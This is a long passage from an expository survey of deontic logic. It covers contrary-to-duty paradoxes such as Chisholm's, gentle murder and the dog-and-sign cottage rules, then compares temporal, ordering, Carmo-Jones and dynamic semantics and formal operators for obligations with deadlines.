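Dates alone don't solve the older problems with the material conditional. In 2005 Sven Danielsson combined dated operators with a restricted rule of inference, which blocks the usual derivation of Prior's result that a forbidden act commits you to anything at all. But Hansen showed that the result can still be derived if you have some unrelated duty. For example, if you ought not to steal and you ought to write a letter, it follows that stealing commits you to adultery.

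Loewer and Belzer therefore rank whole histories, as in the tree above, and distinguish two notions of obligation. The ranking alone determines *prima facie* obligations, O(q/p), which are reasons that other facts can override. Actual obligations also depend on what has happened so far, because they are whatever holds on all the best histories still open. They can change over time. For example, Loewer and Belzer were obliged to finish their article by 1 August 1981 until their editor extended the deadline.

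To get from a prima facie obligation to an actual one, they need to know that no other fact makes a difference. They say that p is *ethically sufficient* for q when, at any given time at which p is settled and q is still possible, q has the same status (obligatory, forbidden or neither) whatever else is the case. Their rule of factual detachment then has four premises:

1. Given p, it ought to be that q.
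2. p is ethically sufficient for q.
3. p is settled at t.
4. q is still possible at t.

It follows that q is actually obligatory at t. Their rule of deontic detachment differs only in the third premise, which becomes "p is obligatory at t". So both kinds of detachment are valid in one system, without the contradiction they produce together when unrestricted.

In the fever example, your contract isn't ethically sufficient for a duty to work, because a fever changes whether you ought to. Loewer and Belzer give a real example, the *Riggs* case, in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. A valid will is a reason why the heir ought to inherit, but the court decided that this heir ought not to, because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. The will and the murder were both settled long before the trial, so a rule based only on whether the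 conditions were settled would have supported both sides.

They illustrate the ranking with a tree that begins with bad luck rather than a violation. On the best histories, Arabella's grandmother stays well. Arabella buys a ticket and calls on one of these histories and does neither on another, so she has no duty to do either. Then her grandmother falls ill. On the best history still open, Arabella buys a ticket and calls, so now she ought to do both. If she fails to buy the ticket, the best remaining history is one where she doesn't call.

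Loewer and Belzer also use ethical sufficiency to explain why people disagree about what follows from Chisholm's sentences. Some readers infer that Arabella ought to call, others that she ought not to, and many hesitate. One cause is that readers lose track of time, and another is that the story doesn't say whether buying or not buying the ticket is all that matters. Her grandmother might be glad of a call either way.

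The extra premise also matters outside deontic logic. In 1964 John Searle claimed to derive an "ought" from an "is". From the fact that Arabella promised to visit, he concluded that she ought to visit. Loewer and Belzer agree that promises create prima facie obligations by definition. But deriving an actual obligation also requires the premise that her promise is ethically sufficient for a duty to visit, which is itself a value judgement.

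This premise is demanding because one can seldom be sure that no further fact is relevant. Loewer and Belzer offer a weaker version that compares only histories with the same past up to the present, so one can rely on everything that has happened so far without listing it. Some judgement about which facts are relevant seems unavoidable. Rönnedal's formula for Friday leaves it implicit in the claim that a conditional obligation is still in force, and stating it explicitly seems better.

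### The breach becomes obligatory

After you break your promise, every open history contains the breach, so the best one does too. By the definition of O, it is now obligatory that you broke your promise.

In such systems, whatever is settled is obligatory, because if p is settled, it holds on all the open histories and therefore on the best ones. The same is true in Rönnedal's model, where only worlds that are still possible can be acceptable. Loewer and Belzer acknowledge how bad this sounds. It is now settled that Hitler murdered millions of Jews in the 1940s, so in their system it now ought to be that he did.

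They reply that the formula is weaker than it seems. It doesn't imply that in the 1930s it ought to be that Hitler would do this, and it doesn't prevent us from blaming him now. It results from counting only what is still achievable as permitted, which suits what Thomason calls the context of deliberation, where someone is deciding what to do. For the context of judgement, where we assess what someone did, they add a second operator for what was obligatory a chosen number of moments earlier. When this operator is set to go back to Monday, it gives the result that you ought to keep your promise.

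This is a reasonable defence of the logic as a guide to action. Nobody can act on an obligation about the past, and the restriction to open histories also gives the principle that "ought" implies "can". But under this logic "you broke your promise" counts as one of your obligations, and no judge or friend would call it obligatory.

One repair is to add the condition that p is obligatory only if it can still fail to happen. Carmo and Jones build a condition of this kind into their detachment rules. On the tree, it removes the breach from your obligations, since by Saturday nothing can undo it. But the combined statement "you broke your promise and you apologise" still counts as obligatory, because it is true on the best open history and can still fail if you don't apologise. This does no harm in practice, since you can make the combined statement true only by apologising, but it shows that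 the definition still takes the breach as given and never counts it as bad.

### The broken duty disappears

The duty to keep your promise has the opposite problem, because it no longer exists after Friday. You don't help your friend on any history that is still open, so O k is false. Won's firefighter loses his duty to help in the same way after he misses the last train, yet he still seems to be failing in it.

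Suppose two people each promised to help a friend on Friday and neither turned up. The first person's friend had cancelled on Thursday, while the second's waited in vain. If the second person owes an apology, their obligations on Saturday differ from the first's. But not every breach creates a secondary duty, and even this one ends once the apology is made or can no longer be made. After that, the two may have exactly the same obligations, although only the second broke a promise.

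A dated formula can refer to an earlier obligation. R₁ O(R₂ k) ∧ R₂ ¬k means that on Monday you have an obligation to keep your promise on Friday, and that on Friday you don't keep it. Because obligations can lapse, this can be true without a violation. It is true of the person whose friend cancelled on Thursday, since he had the obligation on Monday.

A better test uses the last moment when you could still have helped. If you were obliged to help at that moment, and at the next one it is settled that you don't, the obligation has gone unfulfilled. Loewer and Belzer choose the same moment for Arabella's duty to buy her ticket. Their look-back operator must go back far enough to reach a moment when the duty still held, but not so far that you hadn't yet made the promise. Even the better test doesn't distinguish between someone who stays in bed and someone whose train breaks down on the way.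 That requires an account of what each person's choices could guarantee, which stit logics provide.

It is simpler to record the violation when it happens. If Anderson's Viol becomes true at the moment of the breach, every later moment has the violation in its past. In *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021) build violation into the meaning of the formulas. They evaluate norms against traces, which are records of what happened and when, and define both when a trace satisfies a norm and when it violates one. Their language also has time intervals for deadlines and a "reparation" operator, which attaches to a norm a secondary duty that applies if the norm is violated.

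## Violations and secondary duties that hold at the same time

An apology comes after the broken promise, and this delay is what allows dates to separate the duty to apologise from the earlier duty not to. But some secondary duties apply during the violation itself. Prakken and Sergot devised examples about the rules of a holiday cottage. In the best known of them:

- There ought to be no dog.
- If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign.
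- If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
- There is a dog.

The sign has to be up while the dog is there, because it is no use to visitors afterwards.

James Forrester's gentle murder example, published in 1984, leaves even less room for a delay between the violation and the secondary duty. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, and this single act violates the primary obligation and either fulfils or violates the secondary one. Prakken and Sergot point out that distinguishing the time of the violation from the time of the secondary duty doesn't help, because they are the same. Treating the condition as a state of affairs and the duty as an act, as Castañeda did, doesn't help either, since murdering and murdering gently are both acts. In another of Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules, the condition and the duty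 are both states of affairs: there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white.

The gentle murder case also yields a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but by a different derivation. Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". Factual detachment gives O g. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so g → m counts as a logical truth, and O(g → m) is therefore true too. O m then follows by axiom K, so Smith ought to murder Jones.

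### Adding dates to the cottage rules

Let d stand for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a sign", and let R₁ p mean that p is true at the time in question. With dates, the cottage rules become:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R₁ O(R₁ ¬d) | there ought now to be no dog now |
| R₁ O(R₁ ¬s / R₁ ¬d) | given no dog now, there ought to be no sign now |
| R₁ O(R₁ s / R₁ d) | given a dog now, there ought to be a sign now |
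| R₁ d | there is a dog now |

The first two formulas imply, by deontic detachment, that there ought to be no sign. The dog's presence now is settled, so the last two imply, by factual detachment, that there ought to be a sign. Both duties are in force now and concern the sign now, and axiom D rules out such a conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the inconsistency for Rönnedal's temporal system and finds no other plausible way to date the formulas.

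In another example from the same article, a car's doors ought to be closed when you are in it, and if they aren't, a warning light ought to come on as soon as possible afterwards. No particular person has this duty either, but attaching dates to the duties easily resolves the example because the light comes on after the violation. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from the lack of an agent in the rules.

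The first and last cottage formulas already conflict. Acceptable worlds in Rönnedal's system share the actual present, so if there is a dog now, it can't be true that there ought now to be no dog. Such a logic can't express that someone is breaking a rule now.

One could date the rule earlier, so that on Monday there ought to be no dog on Friday. That is consistent with there being a dog on Friday, but the rule has lapsed by the time the owner arrives and wants to cite it. Or the rule could concern the next moment and require the guest to take the dog away, but then the dog's presence now doesn't violate it.

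### Ranking the worlds

Bengt Hansson's operator for conditional obligation needs no dates. It depends only on the best of the worlds where the condition holds. David Lewis developed the same idea in the 1970s. Philosophers and linguists call this approach ordering semantics, and Won describes it as today's orthodox account of "ought" and "if".

The cottage needs four worlds. The world with neither dog nor sign is best, and a dog with a sign is better than a dog without one. The rules don't determine where a sign without a dog belongs, except that it is below the best world. This ranking gives:

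| Formula | Worlds to compare | Best of these | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| O ¬d | all four | no dog, no sign | true |
| O(¬s/¬d) | the two without a dog | no dog, no sign | true |
| O(s/d) | the two with a dog | dog and sign | true |
| O ¬s | all four | no dog, no sign | true |
| O s | all four | no dog, no sign | false |

The rules are consistent with there being a dog, because the actual world needn't be one of the best. Gentle murder works the same way. The best worlds have no murder, and among the worlds with a murder, the best are those where it is gentle. So O(g/m) is true, but O g is false and can't be used to derive O m.

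Lewis's definition makes O(q/p) true when some world with p and q is better than every world with p and ¬q, so it also covers cases where there is no best world, only an endless series of better ones. Saint-Croix and Thomason illustrate the unconditional version with a card game in which Jones wins $50 for picking a face card. If the cards are a queen, a king and a four, he ought to pick the queen or the king. It isn't true that he ought to pick the queen, since the king also wins $50.

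The drawback, as with the promise, is that factual detachment fails. There is a dog, and given a dog there ought to be a sign, but O s is false. If we compare only the worlds with a dog, O s becomes true, but O ¬d, the rule against dogs, becomes false.

A logic can also combine ranking with time, as on the tree of the broken promise. In *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox*, van der Torre and Tan (1998) extended the temporal analysis with a logic that combines temporal and preferential notions. Their interest was practical, as they thought deontic logic could serve as a language for representing knowledge only once its paradoxes were understood. For the cottage, though, any such logic has to compare two sets of worlds at the same moment. The rule against dogs requires worlds without a dog, while the duty to have a sign requires only worlds with a dog.

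### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two sets of worlds, each with its own obligation operator. The *potentially possible* worlds are those that people could still bring about by deciding differently. The *actually possible* worlds are those that remain if we treat their decisions as fixed. Kjos-Hanssen (2016) sets out the definitions in *Models of the Chisholm set*, a translation of a term paper he wrote in 1996 with Jones as his adviser.

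The logic uses a function, called *ob* in later papers, instead of a ranking. The function lists what is obligatory in each context, which is a set of worlds. A proposition is ideally obligatory if *ob* lists it for the set of potentially possible worlds and it is false in at least one of them. It is actually obligatory if the same holds for the set of actually possible worlds. O(q/p) is true if p and q are compatible and *ob* lists q for every context that contains only p-worlds and at least one q-world.

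Suppose a guest has decided to keep her dog at the cottage, though she could still send it home, and hasn't decided whether to put up a warning sign. The dog is in all the actually possible worlds but not in all the potentially possible ones. So ideally there ought to be neither dog nor sign, and actually there ought to be a sign. Both obligations hold now without contradiction because they use different operators, which also keeps them from combining into a duty to have a sign and no dog. The violation is also easy to express, as the ideal obligation that there be no dog together with the fact that there is one.

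The method extends to further violations without adding a new operator for each level. Suppose a fence is required when there is a dog but no sign, and there is a dog but neither a sign nor a fence. The guest's actual duty depends on how much is fixed. If nothing is fixed, she ought to remove the dog. If the dog is fixed, she ought to put up a sign. If the missing sign is fixed as well, she ought to put up a fence.

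The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with every answer to the question of whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action. If both should, the guest must have no sign and also have one. If neither should, the logic gives her no guidance. If only the ideal obligations should, it is unclear what the actual ones are for. Following only the actual obligations seems the most natural answer, but then a mere decision cancels a duty, as it did with the promise.

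If a decision doesn't count as fixed while the guest can still change her mind, she has an actual duty to send the dog away. But she no longer has an actual duty to put up a sign in the meantime, only a duty that there be either a sign or no dog. This seems too weak for a rule meant to protect visitors while the dog is there.

### Trouble with narrower contexts

Carmo and Jones proposed a series of conditions on *ob* between 1997 and 2022. Much of the formal difficulty involves their condition 5(e), under which whatever is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible. Kjos-Hanssen showed with a counterexample in his term paper that 5(e) can conflict with their other conditions, even though it sounds reasonable that losing some other option shouldn't cancel a duty.

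Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a problem in the 2022 system as well. James is taking an exam, and the possible grades are A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. The argument begins with two harmless assumptions:

1. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A.
2. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C.
3. In each of these contexts, then, it ought to be "an A or a C". Adding C makes no difference in the context of A and B, where C can't occur, and adding A makes no difference in the context of C and D.
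4. Since "an A or a C" is obligatory in both contexts, it is obligatory given that he gets an A, B, C or D.
5. By 5(e), it remains obligatory given that he gets a B, C or D, because a C is still possible.
6. In that context "an A or a C" amounts to a C. So given a B, C or D, it ought to be a C.

If James passes or nearly passes but misses an A, it follows that he ought to get a C, even though a B is better and still available. This is a limited form of deontic explosion, in which too many things become obligatory.

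Every step except the fifth holds under ordering semantics. The best of the four grades is an A, which makes "an A or a C" obligatory. Without the A, the best grade left is a B, so "an A or a C" is no longer obligatory. This suggests giving up condition 5(e), which preserves a duty regardless of why it held. In this case, the duty held only because of the A.

The strongest version of the 1997 system, which includes 5(e), has a worse problem. Kjos-Hanssen proves that four of its five conditions produce a full conditional explosion, in which anything still possible is obligatory once someone has violated a duty. If there is a dog at the cottage, for example, there ought to be a sign and there also ought to be no sign. The remaining condition combines any two obligations into one, even if they are incompatible, so it ought to be that there is both a sign and no sign. This contradicts the system's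 requirement that nothing impossible is obligatory.

This problem can be avoided only if a violation leaves just one possible world. He therefore proves that, for finite sets of worlds, every model has a single forbidden world and the only obligation is to avoid it, except in models where nothing is obligatory or only what is certain is obligatory. The cottage example doesn't fit, because it needs two worlds with a dog, one with a sign and one without.

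Later versions combine obligations only when they are compatible. This allows for real conflicts, such as when a man has promised to marry two sisters. The 1997 conditions give more sensible results without 5(e). Kjos-Hanssen shows that in the smallest model that satisfies the remaining conditions and a pair of contrary-to-duty rules, the primary duty applies wherever it can still be fulfilled, and the secondary duty applies only where it can't. This is close to a ranking of worlds. He has checked his results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

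He also quotes a 2000 review by Jaap Hage, who thought it hard for one logic to cover both what is ideally the case and what people ought to do in the real world, unless different parts of it covered each.

### Won's trilemma

Won takes the cottage as evidence that the real puzzle isn't about time or ability, since the rule against dogs still holds whether or not the guest can remove the dog. She sets out three requirements for a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations. For the cottage, they are:

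- *Violation.* The primary obligation still holds although someone has violated it, so O ¬d and d are both true.
- *New duty.* O s follows from d and O(s/d).
- *No tension.* The guest doesn't face incompatible demands. There is no duty both to have a sign and not to have one, and no duty to have a sign and no dog.

She calls this a trilemma because ordering semantics can satisfy any two of the requirements but not all three. If the actual world needn't be among the best, the rules are consistent with the violation, but O s doesn't follow. By her account, assuming instead that the actual world is always among the best restores factual detachment, but O ¬d is then false whenever there is a dog, so violations become impossible.

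Suppose an ordering semantics has factual detachment but not deontic detachment. Then O ¬d and O s are both true, so ¬d and s both hold in all the best worlds. Those worlds therefore contain a sign warning of a dog that isn't there. This is the pragmatic oddity again, so the semantics fails the third requirement.

Another reply is that factual detachment is reasonable without being strictly valid. Someone who accepts that there is a dog and that a dog requires a sign can reasonably conclude that there ought to be a sign. But deontic detachment is still valid and yields a duty not to have a sign, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the guest should follow one conclusion and ignore the other.

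Won's solution builds on her distinction between an "ought" that states a rule and an "ought" that states a judgement about what to do. She compares it to the difference between "normally" and "presumably", which Frank Veltman analysed in 1996. For example, the campus bookstore is normally busy in the afternoon, so presumably it is busy today. If you find it empty, you can no longer say that it is presumably busy, but it is still normally busy in the afternoon.

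Her semantics is dynamic, meaning that a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to what someone accepts. An information state consists of the worlds not yet ruled out and a preference pattern over worlds. A rule changes the preferences, and a fact rules out worlds. A judgement changes nothing. It is a test of whether something holds in all the best remaining worlds. Write O_R for rules and O_J for judgements. The cottage then develops as follows:

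1. At the start, all four worlds are possible and none is better than another.
2. O_R ¬d places the worlds without a dog above those with one.
3. O_R(¬s/¬d) and O_R(s/d) rank the worlds within each group.
4. The fact d rules out the two worlds without a dog.
5. The best world left has a dog and a sign, so O_J s passes the test.

O_J ¬s and O_J(¬d ∧ s) now fail, but O_R ¬d remains accepted because the fact ruled out worlds without changing the preferences. The logic can therefore express the violation as O_R ¬d together with d. Factual detachment is valid in the sense that rules and facts yield judgements, but never new rules.

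Malte Willer proposed a dynamic semantics in 2014 with only one kind of "ought". Both kinds of detachment are valid in it, but learning that Jones doesn't help his neighbours removes his duty to help them. To restore the duty, Willer temporarily puts the excluded worlds back before testing an "ought". Won objects that this makes "I ought to stay put because there are no options" false. The revised semantics also has trouble with exceptions. If Jones ought to help unless he has flu, and he has flu, it can't support the conclusion that he ought not to help.

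A drawback of Won's own account is that it gives "ought" two meanings that English doesn't mark, and she leaves it to context to decide between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Carmo and Jones. Won's distinction is easier to accept, though, because people use "ought" both to state rules and to give advice, and her rules don't lapse when someone decides to break them.

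Time still matters to her judgements, however. In her semantics, accepting a fact rules out all the worlds where it is false. If you accept on Monday that Jones won't help on Friday, you can no longer judge that he ought to, even though he still can. Users of the logic therefore have to keep such predictions out of the information state until Jones can no longer help.

### Several problems in one paradox

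Saint-Croix and Thomason, who divide Chisholm's paradox into several problems, argue that a better conditional alone can't solve it, because the trouble also arises without conditionals. Jones ought to help his neighbours. He won't, so he ought to tell them he isn't coming. In standard deontic logic, it follows that he ought to both help them and tell them he isn't coming, which is clearly false.

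A two-round version of the card game illustrates the same point. Jones chooses the left or right card in each round. Choosing left twice pays $500, left then right pays nothing, right then left pays $250, and right twice pays $350. Jones ought to choose left in the first round. He chooses right, so he ought to choose right in the second. If we combine these two duties, he ought to choose left and then right, the only sequence that pays nothing.

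Their explanation is that "ought" depends on which alternatives the speaker treats as open. Before the game, all four outcomes are open. Once someone has said that Jones chose right, only two remain open, and the better one is to choose right again. The two statements use different sets of alternatives, so we can't combine them.

In a conditional obligation, on this account, the "if" clause narrows the alternatives. Otherwise Jones's duties in the nearest world where he doesn't help would be the same as in ours, so "if he doesn't help, he ought to help" would be true and "if he doesn't help, he ought not to say he is coming" would be false. Factual detachment is then no longer strictly valid, but it still works in conversation because asserting the condition also narrows the alternatives. In the cottage example, the rule against dogs and the duty to have a sign can hold at the same time,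 relative to different alternatives.

On this view, each of Chisholm's sentences is true and natural relative to some set of alternatives, but no single set suits all four. Won finds this puzzling because together they describe one man's situation at one time. She also doubts that the version without conditionals is a general puzzle. Suppose Jones ought to look after his child but won't, so he ought to hire a nanny. It sounds fine to say that he ought to look after his child and hire a nanny. The combination sounds wrong only when there is also a rule against it, such as a rule that he shouldn't hire a nanny if he looks after the child himself. This seems right, and it means the conditional rules contribute more to the paradox than Saint-Croix and Thomason allow.

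Saint-Croix and Thomason's remaining problem concerns general rules. If you receive a bill for cleaning a carpet, you ought to pay it, but not if nobody cleaned the carpet. They compare the rule about the bill to a sentence like "it rains in Seattle", which is true even though some days are dry. You can apply such a rule to your own case unless you know of a reason not to. Linguists disagree about the exact truth conditions of these sentences, so this part of the proposal is unfinished. The carpet case also differs from the cottage rules, because the uncleaned carpet is an exception to the duty to pay, while the dog is a violation of the rule against dogs.

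## Obligations with deadlines

Most of the duties so far apply at a fixed time. You have to help your friend on Friday, and the warning sign has to be up while the dog is there. But someone who owes money can usually pay at any time up to a deadline, and has done nothing wrong until the deadline passes. The operator F ("eventually") sets no deadline, so it can't express such a duty on its own.

### Three readings of "pay before Friday"

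Suppose that on Monday you ought to pay a bill before Friday. This could mean any of three things:

- You have a present duty with a dated content. On Monday, you ought to make it true that you pay before Friday.
- You have a duty that persists until Friday. On each day from Monday to Thursday, you ought to pay.
- You have both. On each day until you pay or Friday comes, you ought to pay before Friday.

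The first reading includes the deadline but leaves open whether you still have the duty on Tuesday. The second makes the duty last but is wrong about when you break it. If "you ought to pay" means that you ought to pay that day, then by the time you pay on Thursday you have broken the duty three times. If it means only that you ought to pay sooner or later, the duty ends on Friday without your having broken it, even if you haven't paid, because you could still pay later. The third reading fits ordinary deadlines best, because you have the duty all week and break it only if Friday comes and you haven't paid.

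### An operator for deadlines

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, express such duties with a single operator, O(ρ ≤ δ). The letter ρ (rho) stands for what you have to achieve, and δ (delta) for the condition that marks the deadline. This can be a date or an event, such as the arrival of a guest. The definition uses the violation constant Viol and the branching futures of CTL. O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at a moment if every future from that moment meets this condition:

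*If δ arrives at some step, and ρ has not held at any step up to and including that one, then Viol holds at that step.*

For example, suppose that at step 0 you receive an invoice due at step 3. Let ρ ("you pay") be true only at the step when you pay, and let δ be true only at step 3.

| You pay at | Has ρ held by step 3? | Must Viol hold at step 3? |
|---|---|---|
| step 2 | yes | no |
| step 3 | yes | no |
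| step 4 | no | yes |

Payment at step 3 is on time because the condition includes the step at which δ arrives. The obligation is in force at step 0 if every future in the tree follows this pattern.

The operator adds nothing to CTL that CTL couldn't already express, because O(ρ ≤ δ) is equivalent to this formula:

¬E(¬ρ U (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬Viol))

In words, in every future where δ arrives and ρ has not yet held, there is a violation. A program that checks CTL formulas can therefore check deadlines too.

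### What follows from a deadline

If you ought to achieve something by a deadline, you also ought to achieve anything weaker by that deadline. O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O((ρ ∨ χ) ≤ δ), where ∨ means "or" and χ is any statement, because if neither ρ nor χ has held, then ρ hasn't. So if you ought to pay an invoice by Friday, you also ought to pay it or burn it by Friday. Standard deontic logic has the same odd consequence, which Alf Ross pointed out in 1941.

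The deadline condition works in the opposite direction. O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O(ρ ≤ (δ ∧ γ)), where γ is any further condition, because a stronger condition holds at fewer steps. If you have to leave before the owner returns, you have to leave before the owner returns with the police. The reverse inference fails, as it should. A duty to pay by Friday doesn't imply a duty to pay by "Wednesday or Friday", because the second deadline arrives on Wednesday.

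A duty to pay by Friday doesn't imply a duty to pay by Saturday unless Viol stays true after the breach. If you haven't paid by Friday, Viol has to hold on Friday, but it may be false again on Saturday.

The duty also persists until you fulfil it. If O(ρ ≤ δ) is true now and ρ is not, O(ρ ≤ δ) is still true at the next step, whatever happens. If δ arrives before ρ has held on a future that starts at the next step, it also does so on the longer future that starts now, because ρ doesn't hold now. Since O(ρ ≤ δ) is true now, Viol must hold when δ arrives. The operator therefore satisfies the third reading, although it was defined as a present duty with a dated content.

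A drawback of persistence is that nobody can cancel the duty. Suppose your creditor might forgive the debt on Wednesday. On the branch where she does, Friday comes without a payment and without a violation. O(pay ≤ friday) is then false on Monday, before she has forgiven anything. One solution is to put the exception into the content, so that by Friday you ought to make it true that "you pay or she forgives the debt". But whoever writes the formula then has to list every possible ground for release in advance.

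### Two deadlines don't make one

In standard deontic logic, two obligations combine into a single obligation to do both, but deadline obligations don't. Suppose you have to visit Paris before Friday and London before Friday. If you go to Paris on Tuesday and London on Wednesday, you meet both deadlines. But you don't meet the combined obligation O((paris ∧ london) ≤ friday), because it requires you to be in both cities at the same moment.

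The operator rightly doesn't combine two duties with the same deadline into a duty to fulfil both at the same step, which could be impossible even when each duty is easy to fulfil separately. For the same reason, O(ρ ≤ δ) and O(¬ρ ≤ δ) can both be in force without conflict. A technician may need the power off at some point before noon to replace a part, and on at some point before noon to test it. The two duties conflict only if δ arrives at once, because ρ and ¬ρ can't both hold at a single step.

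Some extreme cases are less clear. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues (2005), in *Meeting the Deadline*, a companion paper by the same four authors, treat them as choices for the designer of the logic. If the deadline can never arrive, for instance, there are three options:

- There is no such obligation.
- There is always such an obligation, but it is void, because nobody can violate it.
- The agent still has to comply at some point, however distant.

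The operator O(ρ ≤ δ) uses the second option. The third option is closest to what a creditor would want, but like F it sets no time limit.

If the deadline has already arrived, O(ρ ≤ δ) requires that either ρ or Viol holds now. Dignum and colleagues prefer a stricter rule, under which the agent is in violation even if ρ is true. They reason that achieving something takes a step, so to have achieved it by now, the agent would have had to decide earlier.

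### Paying without owing

The 2004 definition has a flaw, which the paper itself points out. If ρ is true now, then O(ρ ≤ δ) is also true now, for every deadline δ. Suppose you buy a friend a coffee. In every possible future, you have bought it before any deadline can pass, so the condition for a violation never arises. The definition therefore implies that you were obliged to buy her a coffee by Friday, and also by the end of the century.

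The same happens if a future achievement is already settled. For example, if you will inevitably pay before Friday, you count as obliged to do so, even if you owe nothing. As in Chisholm's puzzle, the cause is the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false.

Broersen and colleagues repair the definition by adding success conditions. The companion paper explains what is missing. The original condition makes every failure a violation, but it doesn't make a violation depend on a failure. Dignum and colleagues regard the missing half as a causal link, and try to capture it by replacing "if" with "if and only if". In their version, every future has to meet these requirements:

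1. δ arrives at some point, and there is no violation before then.
2. If the agent achieves ρ before δ arrives, there is no violation from then on.
3. If the agent doesn't, there is a violation when δ arrives and at every later step.

Dignum and colleagues also require that the agent *sees to it* that ρ, rather than someone else bringing it about. Suppose you have to write the introduction to a joint paper, and your co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it herself. The introduction exists, but you didn't write it. In their logic, seeing to it that ρ takes one step and guarantees ρ at the next.

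Under the new definition, achieving something no longer implies by itself that you were obliged to do it. If you buy a coffee today and might commit some violation next week, the second requirement fails, so you weren't obliged to buy the coffee. But this is the right answer for the wrong reason, since it depends on next week's possible violation. If in every future you buy the coffee before Friday, Friday comes, and nobody ever violates anything, then all the requirements are met and you count as obliged to buy the coffee.

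A further condition, similar to the one Carmo and Jones use for settled facts, would deal with this case by requiring that the deadline arrive without the achievement in at least one possible future.

The repair also creates a new problem, because each agent has only one violation constant. Suppose you have to pay rent at the end of March and again at the end of April. After you pay in March, some futures still contain a violation because you default in April. The second requirement then fails for March, so under this logic you had no duty to pay the March rent.

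The obvious solution is to give each obligation its own violation constant. Dignum and colleagues suggest unique identifiers for a related reason. Each month's rent is a separate obligation, and one needs to know which of them the tenant has violated. But identifiers also remove the logical connections between obligations. In their example, a researcher has to pay a conference fee and then learns that her department has banned all such payments. These norms conflict, but if each has its own unrelated constant, we can't derive the conflict in the logic. They propose labelling each violation with the obligation's content and deadline instead of an arbitrary name. Viol then becomes an operator with its own logic, though they leave open what that logic should be.

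### Doing something once and keeping something up

Some duties with deadlines require a person to keep a condition true until the deadline, rather than to get something done by then. For example, a bank may require new customers to keep a positive balance for 30 days after they open an account. The duty ends on the thirtieth day, and a customer can violate it on any day before that.

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes *achievement* obligations, which require something to be true at least once before the deadline, from *maintenance* obligations, which require it to be true throughout. Prohibitions are maintenance obligations, since you have to avoid the forbidden thing the whole time.

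The two kinds of obligation differ in when a violation can occur. If you owe a payment by Friday, you can't be in breach on Wednesday. If you have to keep your balance positive until Friday, you are in breach on Wednesday as soon as it drops below zero, and topping up the account on Thursday doesn't undo the breach.

A maintenance operator is easy to define in the style of O(ρ ≤ δ). It requires that in every future, at every step before δ arrives, Viol holds if ρ doesn't. Unlike achievement obligations, two maintenance obligations with the same deadline combine into an obligation to keep both conditions true at once. For example, if you have to keep your balance positive and your address up to date until Friday, any step at which either condition fails is a violation.

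A formula can easily confuse achieving something before a deadline with maintaining it until the deadline. Governatori and colleagues report that earlier work writes the obligation to achieve φ before the deadline δ as an obligation that φ U δ. With the "until" of LTL, this would require φ to hold at every step until δ, so a debtor with a Friday deadline would have to keep paying until Friday. An achievement obligation needs something more like ¬δ U φ, where the deadline doesn't come until the debtor has paid.

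### Rules for invoices and wedding cakes

Governatori and colleagues define deadlines using a defeasible logic, in which rules can override other rules, rather than by quantifying over futures. They do this because normative rules have exceptions, which can't be distinguished from violations in a logic where no rule can be overridden. Time is a line of separate instants with a last one, called *max*, and each conclusion holds over an interval.

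For an invoice that a customer has to pay within 30 days, there are three rules:

1. If you receive the invoice at time t, you ought to pay from t to *max*.
2. If you ought to pay and do pay, you no longer ought to pay at the next instant.
3. If you still ought to pay 31 days after receiving the invoice, there is a violation.

Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0 and you pay on day 20. The first rule gives you a duty to pay with no end date. The second is meant to end that duty on day 21, so that the third never applies. Taken literally, though, the second rule cancels the duty only for day 21. The duty returns on day 22 under the first rule, and you are in violation on day 31 even though you have paid. A small change fixes this by making the second rule cancel the duty for every later day as well.

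Under the first rule, the duty continues after its deadline. That is right for an invoice, because a late customer still owes the money. But a baker has to deliver a wedding cake before the wedding, and the guests have no use for it afterwards. Governatori and colleagues represent this by ending the obligation's interval at the wedding instead of at *max*. A baker who hasn't delivered by then has violated the obligation but no longer has a duty to deliver.

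Governatori and colleagues think that whether a duty survives its deadline depends on conventions about the deadline's purpose. The wording doesn't settle it, since "deliver by Saturday" can express a duty that survives or one that doesn't. In similar examples from Dignum and colleagues, there is no point in submitting a paper after the conference deadline, but a driver who doesn't pay a traffic fine by the end of the month still has to pay it. Maintenance obligations never survive, because by definition they end at the deadline.

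The rules also cover what happens when someone misses a deadline. The late customer owes an additional fine, and the bank blocks the overdrawn account. If the cake doesn't arrive, the couple may no longer have to pay for it. Some obligations have no explicit sanction. Dinner guests have to arrive before dinner, and they miss it if they don't. A permission can also have a deadline, such as the right to return a product within 30 days of delivery. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* applies the same classification to the clauses of a type of contract used in practice.

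### After the deadline

Under the 2004 operator, every duty formally outlasts its deadline, as the invoice does. O(ρ ≤ δ) persists at each step where ρ doesn't hold, including the step where δ arrives. But if δ is true only at step 3, the debtor can't violate the obligation from step 4 onward, even if she never fulfils it.

Defining δ instead as "it is step 3 or later" fixes this. If you pay at step 6, Viol holds at steps 3, 4 and 5 but need not hold from step 6 on. The violation lasts exactly as long as the delay, which could be useful for calculating interest.

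Under the repaired operator, every obligation ends when the deadline δ arrives, as with the cake, but a violation is permanent. Dignum and colleagues admit that this conflicts with practice, where people can often make up for a violation by paying a penalty. They suggest dropping the permanence and adding a principle that every violation triggers a sanction.

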